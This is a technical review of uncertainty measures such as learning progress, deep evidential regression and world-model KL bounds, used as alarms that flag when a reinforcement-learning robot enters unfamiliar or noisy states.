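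Together, the tests are good evidence that learning progress resists noise better than the alternatives when it guides exploration. It also requires only modest computation, because it trains two networks instead of the several in an ensemble.

### People and random activities

Research on human curiosity inspired Hou and colleagues. In *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration*, Ten, Kaushik and colleagues (2021) asked 382 people to guess which of two foods cartoon monsters liked. The tastes of three monster families followed rules, each harder than the last, while the fourth family's tastes were random. After practicing with each family, the players made 250 guesses, choosing a family for each one.

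A model of the players' choices worked best when it included both their recent success rate and their learning progress, measured as the change in success within the last 15 guesses. Players guided mainly by progress chose the random family less often than those guided mainly by success rate. In the progress-guided group, 64% mastered all three rules, compared with 35% in the other group.

But the players whom Ten and colleagues had told to learn as much as possible spent 36.9% of their time on the random family, compared with the 25% that an equal split would give. If people judge progress from so few guesses, chance may partly explain this. When answers are random, the difference between the success rates in the first seven and last eight guesses has a standard deviation of 26 percentage points, so a player will often seem to be improving.

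Two other studies found that learning progress affects exploration alongside novelty. *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration* (Poli, Meyer and colleagues) found that adults stayed longer in an environment when they were learning more from it. *Exploration in 4‐year‐old children is guided by learning progress and novelty* (Poli, Meyer and colleagues, 2024) found similar preferences in 102 children playing a touchscreen game.

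Seeking novelty can also draw people to the noisy TV. In *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments*, Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues had 57 people search for money in a network of 61 images. Fifty of the images formed a region without rewards, where most actions led to a random image. People kept returning to this region, some even after finding the largest prize. A preference for rarely seen images explained their choices better than surprise or information gain. Modirshanechi and colleagues compare the task to switching channels or scrolling through videos, which offers more variety than gray static. The result counts against the idea that tracking learning progress protects people from random distractions, but it doesn't rule out that they track it.

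### The score as an alarm

A frozen model makes no progress in any state. With γ-Progress, the old copy of the model eventually matches the current one, so the score is zero everywhere, including on the new tile. With LPM, if both networks are frozen, the score is the usual log error minus the actual log error. Reversing the sign gives the logarithm of the ratio of the error to its usual size. This is essentially the earlier correction for noise, and it is just as unreliable in states unlike the training data.

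If the models keep learning, the scores for single readings look like this in the five test cases. The figures assume that the error model has learned the usual log error exactly and treats the new tile like an old one:

| Case | LPM score |
|---|---|
| The familiar die | +1.8 for a three or four, −0.4 for a two or five, −1.4 for a one or six |
| The static screen | 0 for every frame |
| The weather (20% chance of rain) | +0.6 on a dry day, −2.2 on a wet one |
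| The new tile | About −7.3 on the first step, positive once the model begins to learn |
| The swapped die | −1.4 for each six until the next update, then positive while the model learns |

The static screen causes no trouble because its error is always 0.25 per pixel. On the new tile, the outcome is 2 away from the prediction and the usual noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, as in the earlier examples. The large error makes the score strongly negative, so an alarm triggered by progress does not fire on the first step. It can fire only after the robot has collected data on the tile and trained on it. If the tile is lava, the robot may be destroyed before then.

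In *Why learning progress needs absolute values*, Chartouny, Girard and Khamassi (2024) argue that a rise in error should count as well as a fall. This would immediately give the new tile a score of 7.3 but wouldn't help an alarm that uses single readings. When one number has normal noise, a lucky guess pushes the LPM score above 7.5 in 1% of ordinary readings, so a threshold with that false-alarm rate would narrowly miss the tile. Absolute values also stop positive and negative scores from canceling, so the die would average 1.2 instead of zero. They make more sense after smoothing, when most of the noise has averaged out.

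Smoothing takes time, however. The score for a single noisy number has a standard deviation of 2.2. To recognize an update that halved the squared error, a detector with a 1% false-alarm rate has to average about 56 readings, and even then it succeeds only half the time. An image with 100 independently noisy pixels needs only one frame, because averaging over the pixels reduces the standard deviation to 0.14.

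The closest thing to a test of the alarm comes from the game *Montezuma's Revenge*. LPM's score had fallen as the agent ran out of new things to learn, then jumped when the agent entered an unfamiliar part of the game after about 20 million steps. This result is encouraging, but the agent was training throughout, and nobody measured how soon the score rose or how often it rose for no reason.

### Sorting past alarms

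Learning progress is more useful after an alarm than during one. Once another detector has flagged several states and the robot has recorded enough data in each, an engineer can train a copy of the world model on half of the recordings from each state and compare the original and the copy on the other half. If the squared error on the tile falls from 4 to 0.01, the model was missing information that the new data supplied. If the error on the static screen stays at 0.25 per pixel, the new data didn't help. The split is needed because a large network can memorize the frames it trains on, including frames of static.

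The training data must come from the flagged states themselves, or the engineer could wrongly file the new tile with the static.

Even with the right data, an error that doesn't fall doesn't prove that a state is random, because the model may be too small or lack a necessary sensor. Blad, Längkvist and Loutfi (2026), in *Gradient-Momentum Coupling*, add that training sometimes stalls for a long time before suddenly improving, and that the error can even rise temporarily before the model gets better. They apply this criticism to LPM too, since it estimates a change in error.

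Their alternative score measures how strongly an observation pushes the model's weights in directions in which they have recently been moving. Random outcomes push the weights in inconsistent directions, so their effects mostly cancel out. In a test with four groups of images, whose labels ranged from fully predictable to 75% noise, an agent rewarded for prediction error chose the noisiest group, while an agent using the new score attended to all four nearly equally. This is better for exploration, but an alarm would need the noisy groups to score close to zero. The score also exists only while the model is training.

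If a prediction error persists after training on new data and people can trace it to a screen or a die, a higher alarm threshold for that source is justified. An alarm was correct if its error fell with the new data, because the robot was in an unfamiliar state, and someone still has to check the reward there.

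## Deep evidential uncertainty

In deep evidential regression, a single frozen network outputs an estimate of its epistemic uncertainty with every prediction, so a detector can compute the score before the agent acts. This requires neither data from the unfamiliar state nor a model that is still training, both of which are needed to measure learning progress.

### Four numbers for each prediction

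A network with a variance head predicts one mean and one variance. Amini, Schwarting and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Evidential Regression*, treat both as unknown. For each number to be predicted, their network outputs four values, γ, ν, α and β. These define a normal-inverse-gamma distribution, which gives a probability to every possible pair of mean μ and variance σ². The variance follows an inverse-gamma distribution with parameters α and β. Given the variance, the mean follows a normal distribution centered on γ with variance σ²/ν. This leads to three formulas:

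- prediction = γ
- aleatoric uncertainty = average of σ² = β/(α − 1)
- epistemic uncertainty = variance of μ = β/[ν(α − 1)]

The formulas require α to be greater than 1. The epistemic part is the aleatoric part divided by ν.

Statisticians use the same distribution for exact Bayesian updating, where ν acts as the number of readings behind the estimate of the mean and grows by one with each new reading. If the network's ν were such a count, the score in a state with noise variance v would be about v/n after n visits, the same as for a large ensemble. But ν is only an output of the network, and the network's inputs don't include the number of readings it has been trained on.

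### The loss and the evidence penalty

Nobody observes μ or σ² either, so training has to rely on the outcome y. Averaging over all the possible means and variances gives a Student-t distribution for y, a bell curve with heavier tails than the normal distribution. Its center is γ, it has 2α degrees of freedom (the fewer there are, the heavier the tails), and its squared scale is

β(1 + ν)/(να).

The loss for one outcome is

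−log(Student-t density at y) + λ × |y − γ| × (2ν + α).

The first term rewards a good fit. The second is the evidence penalty, where 2ν + α is the network's estimate of its total evidence and λ sets the penalty's strength. A high evidence estimate adds nothing to the loss if the prediction is exactly right and a lot if it is far off. Amini and colleagues report that the network is overconfident with λ = 0 and overestimates its uncertainty if λ is too high. The hope is that a network trained to give low evidence estimates where it predicts badly will also give them for inputs unlike its training data.

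The method is attractive for an alarm because it needs only one network, one pass through it and no examples of unfamiliar states. Amini and colleagues tested it on nine standard datasets, where a prediction took about 1 millisecond, compared with 3 to 4 milliseconds for an ensemble of five networks with similar accuracy. They also trained a network on a noisy cubic curve, y = x³, with x between −4 and 4. Its epistemic uncertainty grew outside that range, as it should.

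### One likelihood, many splits

The data don't determine how the network should divide its uncertainty into the two parts. Since ν and β affect the Student-t distribution only through its scale, a change in one can cancel a change in the other. With α = 2, the following three settings all give a squared scale of 6 and 4 degrees of freedom:

| ν | β | Aleatoric | Epistemic | Sum | Total evidence (2ν + α) |
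|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 | 9 | 3 | 12 | 8 |
| 1 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 12 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 3 |

All three fit any dataset equally well, so data can determine the total uncertainty but not how much of it comes from chance and how much from ignorance. Chance accounts for three quarters of the uncertainty in the first, and ignorance accounts for two thirds of it in the last.

This is because the loss scores each outcome separately, so it can't use the shared direction of errors that suggests ignorance. A single reading shows only how far it fell from the predicted mean γ, not whether that mean was wrong or the noise was large.

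The evidence penalty does distinguish between the three settings, but for the wrong reason. It is smallest in the last row, and it shrinks further if ν is lowered and β is set to 12ν/(1 + ν), which leaves the fit unchanged. The epistemic part is then 12/(1 + ν), which approaches the full 12 as ν approaches zero. Meinert, Gawlikowski and Lavin (2022), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Evidential Regression*, point out that the loss can be lowered this way whatever the data are. A network trained to the minimum would therefore classify all of its uncertainty as epistemic, even for a fair die.

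### What the score tracks in practice

Meinert and colleagues wanted to know why the method often gives sensible results anyway. They trained 50 networks on 1,000 points from the cubic curve, with noise of standard deviation 3, and tracked the four outputs during training.

The penalty lowers ν in proportion to the current error. ν therefore falls fastest early in training, especially where the errors are largest, and almost stops falling as the predictions improve. Its final value depends mostly on the errors in the first rounds of training. Meinert and colleagues conclude that the epistemic score actually measures how quickly the network converged at each point.

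The cubic curve may make such a score look better than it should. An untrained network predicts values near zero, so its early error is about 64 at x = 4 but only about 1 at x = 1. This would leave ν lowest at the edges of the data. A network that continued this trend beyond them would show high epistemic uncertainty there, but only because the curve is steep.

The fitted Student-t distribution had about the right width, 3, but the aleatoric estimate peaked at a standard deviation of about 0.7. That is a variance of about 0.49 out of a total of at least 9, so the network classified more than nine tenths of the uncertainty as epistemic, even though the region was full of data and nearly all the uncertainty there came from noise.

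Meinert and colleagues suggest instead using the width of the Student-t distribution as the aleatoric estimate and 1/√ν as the epistemic one. But noise still affects 1/√ν, as they showed with a curve that is zero everywhere except for a narrow spike. The noise variance was 0.0001 to the left of the spike and 0.01 to the right. Typical errors were therefore ten times larger on the right and pushed ν ten times as strongly, which made the epistemic estimate asymmetric around the spike.

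Their correction divides the error in the penalty by the width of the Student-t distribution. For the spike they used a simpler version with a normal distribution:

log σ² + (1 + λν) × (y − γ)²/σ², where σ² = β/ν.

With this loss, the epistemic estimate was roughly symmetric around the spike, because a noisy state no longer pushes ν down harder than a quiet one. If the average squared error in a state is E, the best choice of σ² is (1 + λν)E, and the average loss is then log E + log(1 + λν) + 1. The term that contains ν doesn't depend on E. However, that term is still lowest at ν = 0, so the result still depends on when training stops. Meinert and colleagues say they can't fundamentally fix the problem.

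*A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk* (2026) compares such estimates with known correct values and finds that, in methods based on the normal-inverse-gamma distribution, the two parts rise and fall together much more than they should. One reason is that both formulas contain β/(α − 1). The evidence penalty adds to the effect.

### More data, same uncertainty

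In *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024) draw 100 training sets, train an ordinary network on each, and measure how much the predictions vary. They compare this spread with the spread an evidential network outputs, which should be about the same.

On the cubic curve, evidential networks predicted the average well but misjudged the spread, and 40 networks that were trained on the same 1,000 points and differed only in their starting weights gave very different results. This test used a general term that rewards spread-out distributions in place of Amini and colleagues' penalty. Jürgens and colleagues prove that a term of this kind acts as an "uncertainty budget". The designer's choice of λ fixes the total epistemic uncertainty over the training points, and the network can only distribute it among them.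 They conclude that the scores have no meaning as quantities, although the ranking of inputs by score may still be informative.

*Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?* (Shen, Ryu and colleagues, 2024) proves a sharper result for networks that predict categories. Such a network outputs a positive number for each category, which acts as a count of supporting examples. Together these counts define a Dirichlet distribution over the possible probabilities of the categories. For a large family of losses, the best count for a category with true probability p is 1 + p/λ.

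For the six faces of a die and λ = 0.0001, the counts add up to 10,006 regardless of the number of rolls, which doesn't appear in the formula. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026) show in *Generalized Evidential Deep Learning* that the mutual information is about (K − 1)/(2S) nats for K categories and a total count of S, so here it is about 0.00025 nats. By the earlier formula for ensembles, it should be about 0.25 nats after ten rolls and 0.0000025 after a million. The evidential score is the same after either number of rolls, and is about right only after 10,000. In Shen and colleagues' experiments on images, the epistemic uncertainty also hardly changed as the training set grew, even though accuracy improved.

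Their theorem doesn't cover Amini and colleagues' loss, and they refer to Meinert and colleagues for an analysis of it. But the practical consequence is similar, since neither score measures how much the agent has seen.

Liu and colleagues defend the categorical methods by giving them a Bayesian interpretation. They treat the counts as the result of a Bayesian update whose strength the designer can set. They treat the score as uncertainty about the probabilities of the outcomes, given one fixed set of network weights. This makes the assumptions explicit but leaves out uncertainty about the weights. They accept that the epistemic uncertainty doesn't fall to zero even with unlimited data.

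### The five test cases

Suppose a world model with Amini and colleagues' four outputs has learned the familiar die well enough that the two parts of its uncertainty add up to the true variance, 2.92. The score is then 2.92/(1 + ν). It falls to 0.01, the threshold used earlier for ensembles, when ν is about 291. With ν = 9 the score is 0.29, and with ν = 0.1 it is 2.65.

The evidence penalty keeps pushing ν down throughout training because the error on the die never goes away. That error averages 1.5, compared with 0.08 in a quiet state where the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, so the penalty pushes ν down about 19 times as hard for the die. More experience can therefore raise the score of a familiar die, which is a new form of the noisy-TV problem. Meinert and colleagues' correction divides each error by the width of the distribution, which reduces the ratio from 19 to about 1.1.

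The categorical version avoids this problem. Its total count is the same for every familiar input, however random the outcome. The score is 0.00025 nats for a fair die and 0.00021 nats for a die that the network has learned always lands on six. This constancy makes the score a poor measure of knowledge, but it is useful in an alarm because it keeps noise from raising the score.

In the regression version, the static screen behaves like the die. Each pixel has a variance of 0.25 and an error that never shrinks, so its score can rise as high as 0.25. If each pixel is treated as a choice between two categories, the score stays low once the network has learned that both are equally likely after every frame.

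The regression version has a different weakness when rain is coded as 0 or 1. If it rains on 20% of days and α is below 2, the loss has no minimum. The network can predict no rain with ever greater certainty, because the heavy tails of the Student-t distribution penalize the occasional wet day only lightly. Both uncertainties then shrink towards zero, so the detector raises no alarm even though the forecast is wrong one day in five. The categorical version doesn't have this problem.

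On the new tile, the score depends on how the network extrapolates ν, α and β from the old tiles, since neither loss constrains them there. The regression score also has a ceiling, because the epistemic part can't exceed the total variance. If the network predicts the outcome on the tile with a total standard deviation of 0.1, the score is at most 0.01, even with ν close to zero. A threshold high enough to exclude a die that scores 0.29 would miss this tile. Using 1/√ν as the score removes the ceiling, but the tile still scores high only if the network outputs a low ν for it.

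Like a frozen ensemble, a frozen evidential network fails to detect the swapped die. If the network keeps learning, each six at first produces an error of 2.5, compared with the usual average of 1.5. These larger errors push ν down faster and may raise the score for a while. The score then falls as the network learns to predict six.

### Ranking unfamiliar inputs

An alarm mainly needs unfamiliar states to score higher than familiar ones. Meinert and colleagues defend the method as a rule of thumb for this reason. They write that if a person takes over when uncertainty is high, the exact uncertainty value matters less, and a method that needs no unfamiliar examples is still highly valuable.

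Shen and colleagues also think evidential networks are better understood as detectors of unfamiliar inputs than as measures of uncertainty. They trained several kinds on photographs from either 10 or 100 categories and tested them on other images. The table gives the percentage of pairs of one familiar and one unfamiliar image in which the unfamiliar image scored higher, so guessing would give 50%. Belief Matching is a typical evidential method. The distilled ensemble is a single evidential network trained to reproduce the spread of predictions from 100 ordinary networks.

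| Unfamiliar images | Belief Matching, 10 categories | Distilled ensemble, 10 categories | Belief Matching, 100 categories | Distilled ensemble, 100 categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 97.5% | 95.8% | 71.5% | 78.1% |
| Clothing | 93.6% | 92.7% | 74.6% | 79.6% |
| Other photographs | 87.4% | 89.0% | 71.4% | 76.6% |
| Distorted familiar photographs | 98.8% | 95.7% | 64.8% | 68.4% |

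Belief Matching ranked the images well with 10 categories, despite not being trained on unfamiliar ones, but was much less reliable with 100. With 10 categories, another evidential method, which estimates how common each input is, ranked the unfamiliar image higher in only 15% to 26% of pairs, far worse than guessing. On simple two-dimensional data, Belief Matching didn't distinguish regions with data from regions without. None of these tests includes a familiar but random input like the die, so they don't show whether such inputs keep a low score.

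Meinert and colleagues repeated one of Amini and colleagues' experiments, in which a network estimates distances from indoor photographs, and found another possible reason for the good rankings. The epistemic score was almost identical to the width of the Student-t distribution, which includes the noise. An ordinary network with a variance head behaved similarly. With longer training, its predicted standard deviation became a worse estimate of the noise but better at separating unfamiliar images from familiar ones. The method may therefore detect unfamiliar images through its total uncertainty. If so, separating epistemic uncertainty from noise contributes little, and the detector could also flag a scene merely because it is noisy.

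### Repairs

The fix with the best theoretical support gives the network a meaningful target. In a method they call Bootstrap Distillation, Shen and colleagues train 100 models, each on a random 80% of the data, then train one evidential network to reproduce how much the models' predictions vary. Its epistemic uncertainty fell steadily as the training set grew, and with 10 categories it ranked 90% to 98% of the pairs correctly. The robot runs only one network, although the designer has to train 101. The network also has the same limits as the ensemble, and because it learns from the ensemble only on familiar inputs, its output on a new tile is an extrapolation.

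Other repairs adjust the training. According to *EviDep* (2026), Wu and colleagues (2024) studied how evidence shrinks in deep evidential regression and added a loss term to counteract it. *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026) accepts the criticism but still uses an evidential network as a rough guide. Its training rewards spread-out distributions and stops early, before the distribution can collapse to a single point. This fits Meinert and colleagues' finding that the useful information comes from the path of training rather than its end.

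### Stairs and roads

Evidential networks require little computation, which continues to attract people who build agents. *DRO-EDL-MPC* (2025) feeds the uncertainty of a car's perception network into the safety constraint of the car's controller. *Overcoming Non-stationary Dynamics with Evidential Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025) uses the normal-inverse-gamma distribution for reinforcement learning in environments whose behavior changes, and *Uncertainty-Driven Replay Memory for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses evidential uncertainty to manage an agent's stored experience.

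A four-legged robot that climbs stairs provides a more direct test of unfamiliar states. In *ELLIPSE*, Dong, Chung and colleagues (2026) trained an evidential network on human demonstrations from 21 staircases. From a laser scan, the network predicts the next five points on the robot's path, half a meter apart, each with a region meant to contain the true point. They chose this network over an ensemble because an ensemble's several passes would take too long on the robot.

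The regions were about the right size on the training staircases but too small on new ones. Dong and colleagues explain that the network learns its uncertainty from errors on familiar data, so a prediction can fail badly on an unfamiliar input without any rise in uncertainty.

They added artificial scans from positions and angles slightly off the demonstrated path. They then rescaled the regions using data from two of the four new staircases and tested them on the other two. Regions meant to contain the true point 90% of the time did so 84% to 92% of the time, depending on the point. When neither training nor rescaling used the artificial scans, the figure was only 49% to 73%.

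These changes help the robot climb, but they are less useful for an alarm. The artificial scans make some unfamiliar positions familiar instead of helping to detect them. The rescaling requires data from new staircases, which removes one of the method's main advantages. It also preserves the order of the scores, so it can't correct cases where an unfamiliar state scores below a familiar one. Dong and colleagues also built a planner that relies less on uncertain points. When the network was trained without artificial scans, the robot still ran into obstacles because the network assigned low uncertainty to points that were wrong.

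## The signals as safety alarms

An alarm can fail even when its estimates of uncertainty are accurate, if they measure something other than what its operators need to know.

### Familiar is not the same as predictable

Alice checked her reward on grass and dirt, and she wants to know when the robot leaves those conditions. Whether the robot can predict what happens next is a separate matter, so there are four cases:

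| | Predictable | Random |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar** | The usual floor | The static screen |
| **Unfamiliar** | The new tile | The first days in a new climate |

An alarm for unfamiliar states should fire in the bottom row, but prediction error is high in the right-hand column. An alarm based on prediction error would therefore be correct for the usual floor and the new climate, but it would fire falsely in the top-right case and miss the bottom-left one.

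If the screen was on when Alice checked the reward, the reward probably still holds there, because static doesn't change the value of reaching the target. The new tile could be a glass panel that carries the robot safely but scratches under its wheels. The robot may predict every movement on the glass correctly while following a reward that doesn't account for scratches.

Predicting the reward as well doesn't solve this. Domberg and Schildbach track the error in the predicted reward because it shows whether a change affects the robot's performance. But on the glass panel, the written reward arrives exactly as predicted. The signals measure uncertainty about what will happen next, including the next reward, but not about whether the reward is right.

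Familiarity is only a proxy for what Alice wants to know. *World Models for Anomaly Detection during Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Inference* assumes that a large world-model error means the observation is unfamiliar to the policy, since the world model and the policy learned from the same data. That is plausible for the policy, but Alice's checks may cover much less than the training data. If the robot practiced on a million simulated floors and she checked fifty of them, the alarm should stay silent on all million, including those she never checked.

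### Dangers the agent knows about

A familiar random state can still be dangerous. Suppose a robot regularly crosses a windy bridge, and long experience shows that a gust blows it off in 2% of crossings. The reward is 5 points for a safe crossing and −100 for a fall, so the average is 2.9 points per attempt and the robot keeps crossing. Over 30 crossings, its chance of falling at least once is about 45%. An alarm for unfamiliar states should be silent here, but the operators would still want to know about the risk of a fall.

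This is a reason to report aleatoric uncertainty separately instead of discarding it. *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation* (Zhang, 2026) does so for an agent that runs a local power grid. Solar output, demand and electricity prices vary at random in normal operation, while a heat wave, storm damage or falsified sensor data may put the agent in states it wasn't trained on.

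The agent's critic, a network that estimates future reward, predicts a whole distribution of possible returns. An ensemble or dropout supplies several versions of this distribution, and the method uses the distances between them to separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. It reports the aleatoric uncertainty as operating risk. If the epistemic uncertainty for the agent's chosen action exceeds a threshold, a slower conventional optimizer takes over.

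Predicting returns instead of observations helps with the noisy TV. Static that has no effect on the reward adds nothing to the spread of returns, so neither kind of uncertainty should rise once the critic has learned that the static doesn't matter. But the returns still come from the written reward. If every version of the critic wrongly extrapolates that lava is as good as dirt, their predictions will agree and the optimizer will never take over.

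### Early tests with agents

Researchers had used uncertainty about future reward as an alarm several years earlier. In *Uncertainty-based Out-of-Distribution Classification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Sedlmeier, Gabor and colleagues gave a network ten output heads, each estimating the value of an action, and used the variance among those estimates as the score. They trained agents in a small grid world and a moon-landing game, then moved the grid world's starting positions and goals, and the game's landing pad, progressively further from their training positions.

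The ensembles detected large changes well. Their best F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of unfamiliar states detected, was 0.903 out of 1 in the landing game. Adding fixed random networks to the heads helped, but a version based on dropout didn't give usable results.

The study covered only deterministic worlds, so it had no noisy TV. Its threshold, one standard deviation above the average score in familiar states, was also low for a practical alarm. If those scores followed a normal distribution, about 16% of familiar readings would exceed it. At ten readings per second, that is about 5,700 false alarms an hour.

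*Disentangling Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty in Reinforcement Learning* (Charpentier, Senanayake and colleagues, 2022) sets out four requirements for an agent's uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty should fall as the agent trains longer in one environment, and should be higher in environments very different from the training environment. Choosing actions by sampling from the epistemic uncertainty should make the agent learn faster and generalize better than sampling from the aleatoric uncertainty.

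They compared dropout, ensembles, evidential networks and deep kernel learning, in which a network compresses the state and a statistical model estimates the uncertainty from the compressed version. In their summary of the methods' properties, only evidential networks meet all four requirements. They marked dropout and ensembles as failing the two that matter most for an alarm, which are that uncertainty should fall with training and rise in different environments. Ensembles were marked down because they lack guarantees, not because they had been shown to fail.

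The later results of Shen and colleagues on evidential networks, and of Jain and Bates on ensembles, largely reversed this ranking.

Charpentier and colleagues also argue that an agent should be more uncertain in environments where it doesn't generalize. This suits an alarm about the agent's competence, but Alice's robot may generalize well to a new surface and still drive into the lava.

### A bound in place of a threshold

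In these early studies, someone still had to choose a threshold. Zollicoffer and colleagues object that tuning it requires some idea of what will change, but a detector for unfamiliar states should work for changes nobody anticipated. They instead compare several predictions from the same world model.

Their main world model, DreamerV2, summarizes each step in a code. They calculate four probability distributions for this code:

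- F uses the history and the current image.
- H uses only the history.
- X uses only the image, with the history replaced by an empty one.
- N uses neither.

The alarm stays quiet as long as

KL[F ‖ H] ≤ KL[F ‖ N] − KL[F ‖ X].

The left side is the Bayesian surprise about the code. The right side measures how much the image alone improves on having no information. Both sides change at every step, so the designer doesn't set a fixed limit.

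Moving the terms around makes the condition easier to interpret. The alarm fires when

KL[F ‖ X] > average under F of log(H/N).

The right side now measures how much the history helped the model predict this code. If the history made the code seem less likely than it would have with no information, the right side is negative, and the alarm always fires because a KL divergence can't be below zero. The history should ordinarily help the model, so a history that misleads it suggests that the world has changed.

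### The familiar die and the bound

For the die, suppose the code records which face came up, so F is certain. The history shows that the agent is watching a die, so H gives each face a probability of 1/6. With no information, the model considers 60 codes equally likely, and six of them are the faces of the die. From the image alone, it gives the correct face a probability of 95%. The first row below gives the result, and the others change the assumptions (figures in nats):

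| Case | Left side | Right side | Alarm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The die is one of many things the agent sees | 1.79 | 4.04 | No |
| The agent has never seen anything but the die | 1.79 | 1.74 | Yes, at every roll |
| A new tile has its own code, with probability 1/10,000 under H and 1/1,000 under N | 9.21 | 6.86 | Yes |
| A new tile gets the code of an old one, with probability 99% under H and 1/60 under N | 0.01 | 4.04 | No |

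The uncertainty about the roll, ln 6 or 1.79 nats, appears on both sides in the first two rows and cancels, so the bound is better protected against noise than the Bayesian surprise alone. But this protection also requires the history to supply some useful information. In the second row the history supplies none, so even a small error in the prediction from the image alone sets off the alarm.

The static screen leaves less room for such errors. DreamerV2's code has 32 parts with 32 possible values each, which is enough to record all 100 black-or-white pixels. Suppose it records them all, and that the model can infer from the history only that it is looking at the screen rather than at one of nine other equally likely things. The history then contributes 2.30 nats. If the prediction from the image alone gives each pixel's correct color a probability of 99%, its divergence is 1.01 nats and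 the alarm does not fire. At 97%, the divergence is 3.05 nats and the alarm fires on every frame.

The signals miss a swapped die unless the model's summary of the history changes after a long run of sixes, because a six otherwise gives the same four distributions as before.

Zollicoffer and colleagues offer a theoretical guarantee, but it assumes that the image adds nothing to what the model predicted from the history, which is never true when the image shows the result of a die roll. They also acknowledge that the bound can fail even when the world hasn't changed, because KL divergence is not a true distance.

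### Delays and false alarms

The bound did well in tests with grid worlds, Atari games and simulated robots. The main competing method was RIQN, which uses an ensemble of recurrent networks to predict a distribution for each feature of the next observation. Its score measures the average distance between sampled predictions and the actual observation, not disagreement within the ensemble, and adds up deviations over time. Noise can therefore raise the score, just as it raises prediction error.

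In the Atari game *Freeway*, the cars turned black, became invisible or froze. The bound detected each change with an average delay of at most 0.01 steps. In the grid worlds, its average delay was below one step, compared with up to six for RIQN. The delay measure also penalizes premature alarms.

Results depended on the type of world model. When Zollicoffer and colleagues adapted the bound to a transformer-based model, the average delay in *Freeway* rose to between 2.8 and 13.4 steps. The original version performed poorly in some cases, including when the joints of simulated robots had increased damping. In one grid world, where a key had become too heavy to pick up, RIQN ranked every changed step above every normal one, while the bound did so in 78% of pairs.

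Without a tuned threshold, the method can also miss many changed steps. *A Simple Way to Incorporate Novelty Detection in World Models* (2023) tested an early version in a maze whose door had disappeared. The underlying score ranked changed steps above normal ones in 94% of pairs, but the bound flagged only 13.6% of the changed steps. A threshold tuned to that case would probably have caught more. The missed steps matter less to an operator who halts the robot at the first alarm, because one early detection is enough.

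The reported false positive rates were at most 0.01 for the bound, while the averages for RIQN were near 0.3. Zollicoffer and colleagues record detections at every time step, but they don't state whether the rate is a share of steps or of episodes. If it is a share of steps, a robot taking ten steps per second would have up to 360 false alarms an hour at a rate of 0.01, and 10,800 at 0.3. If it is a share of episodes, a rate of 0.01 means that one normal run in a hundred contains a false alarm, which is far more useful.

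The early version reported no false positives for the bound in the normal maze. That is encouraging, but a robot's alarm needs a very long test, because even 50,000 normal steps without a false alarm would be consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of about two false alarms an hour at ten steps per second.

A low average false positive rate can also hide failures on the noisy TV. If a robot spends 1% of its time in front of a screen showing static, and the alarm fires on every frame there but nowhere else, its false positive rate is 0.01. Operators would need a separate rate for each familiar source of noise.

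### The unexplored side of the door

An experiment by Zollicoffer and colleagues shows how much the meaning of "familiar" depends on training. An agent learned to carry a key to a door and walk through it to a goal on the right. The researchers then disabled the goal, so that reaching it no longer ended the task, and counted only contact with this fake goal as unfamiliar.

The bound classified only 49% of transitions correctly, and RIQN 21%. Many of the bound's alarms came when the agent looked back through the door. The agent could have seen this view during training, but it had quickly learned that turning around wasted time. Accuracy rose to 91% with another agent trained from both sides of the door.

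Zollicoffer and colleagues describe the original alarms as technically correct but not always what is intended. Those alarms may still be what is wanted from an alarm about the reward, because they pointed to a real gap if nobody had considered what the agent should do on the far side of the door.

Wider exploration trains the world model on more states without anyone checking the reward in them. This removes alarms that are counted as false in the experiment, but it could also remove some that Alice needs. She could keep those by training the detector only on states she has reviewed, even if the policy learns from many more. The detector would then come closer to measuring what she has checked, but it would also raise more alarms in states the robot can handle.

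### Large errors in normal operation

A robot arm in *World Models for Anomaly Detection during Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Inference* shows the problem with using a single threshold in a working agent. The arm had to fetch a ball and hold it at a target. Once it held the ball, the smoothed observation error fell to about 0.4. The experimenters then tripled the elbow's gear ratio, and the error rose to about 1.0.

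Earlier in the same run, however, the error had peaked at about 1.5 while the arm was picking up the ball normally. Any threshold low enough to catch the fault would also have set off an alarm during the pickup. The reward error rose sharply after the fault, so the two signals together are more informative than either alone.

The method also detected a 50% increase in gravity, which made a simulated walking figure fall repeatedly. When the experimenters hit a real 600-gram quadcopter with a broomstick during a test flight, the observation error peaked clearly, although it fluctuated more throughout the flight than in simulation. These demonstrations show that prediction error responds to real disturbances, but they include no false-alarm rates.

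*World Models for Anomaly Detection during Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Inference* warns against treating prediction error as a direct measure of safety. When a broomstick hit the quadcopter, the reward prediction error fell slightly. Whether this error rises or falls depends partly on how close the quadcopter is to its next waypoint, where it earns a large reward.

### Noise as a sign of trouble

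In many tests of agents, noise is something to detect. Zollicoffer and colleagues added random noise to the observations of simulated robots from the 30th step of a run and counted the change as unfamiliar. Charpentier and colleagues included environments with completely random states among those that should raise epistemic uncertainty.

Both choices are reasonable, since a sensor that suddenly becomes noisy is unfamiliar. But a detector that fires at all noise passes such a test as easily as one that fires only at new noise. To tell the two detectors apart, the test would also need noise that was present throughout training.

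Zollicoffer, Chopra and colleagues (2025), in *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition*, instead use the same kind of surprise to choose which sensors an agent relies on. They found that a world model's surprise grew with the intensity of the noise they added to its sensors, so their agent searches for the combination of sensors that gives the least surprise and ignores the rest. During training, they randomly removed sensors so that the model would learn to work without them.

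The experiments tested the agent in simulated driving and navigation tasks, with disturbances such as glare, blocked views and delays. At least one sensor always remained intact. As sensors failed, the agent's performance fell less than the alternatives' did, so ignoring surprising inputs worked well when the surprise came from noise.

The same rule could be dangerous in an unfamiliar place. If the front camera shows lava and the rear camera shows grass, the least surprising combination of sensors may leave out the front camera. The robot can't tell from high surprise alone whether to distrust its sensor or stop. A detector that feeds an alarm should therefore score all the sensors before the agent discards any.

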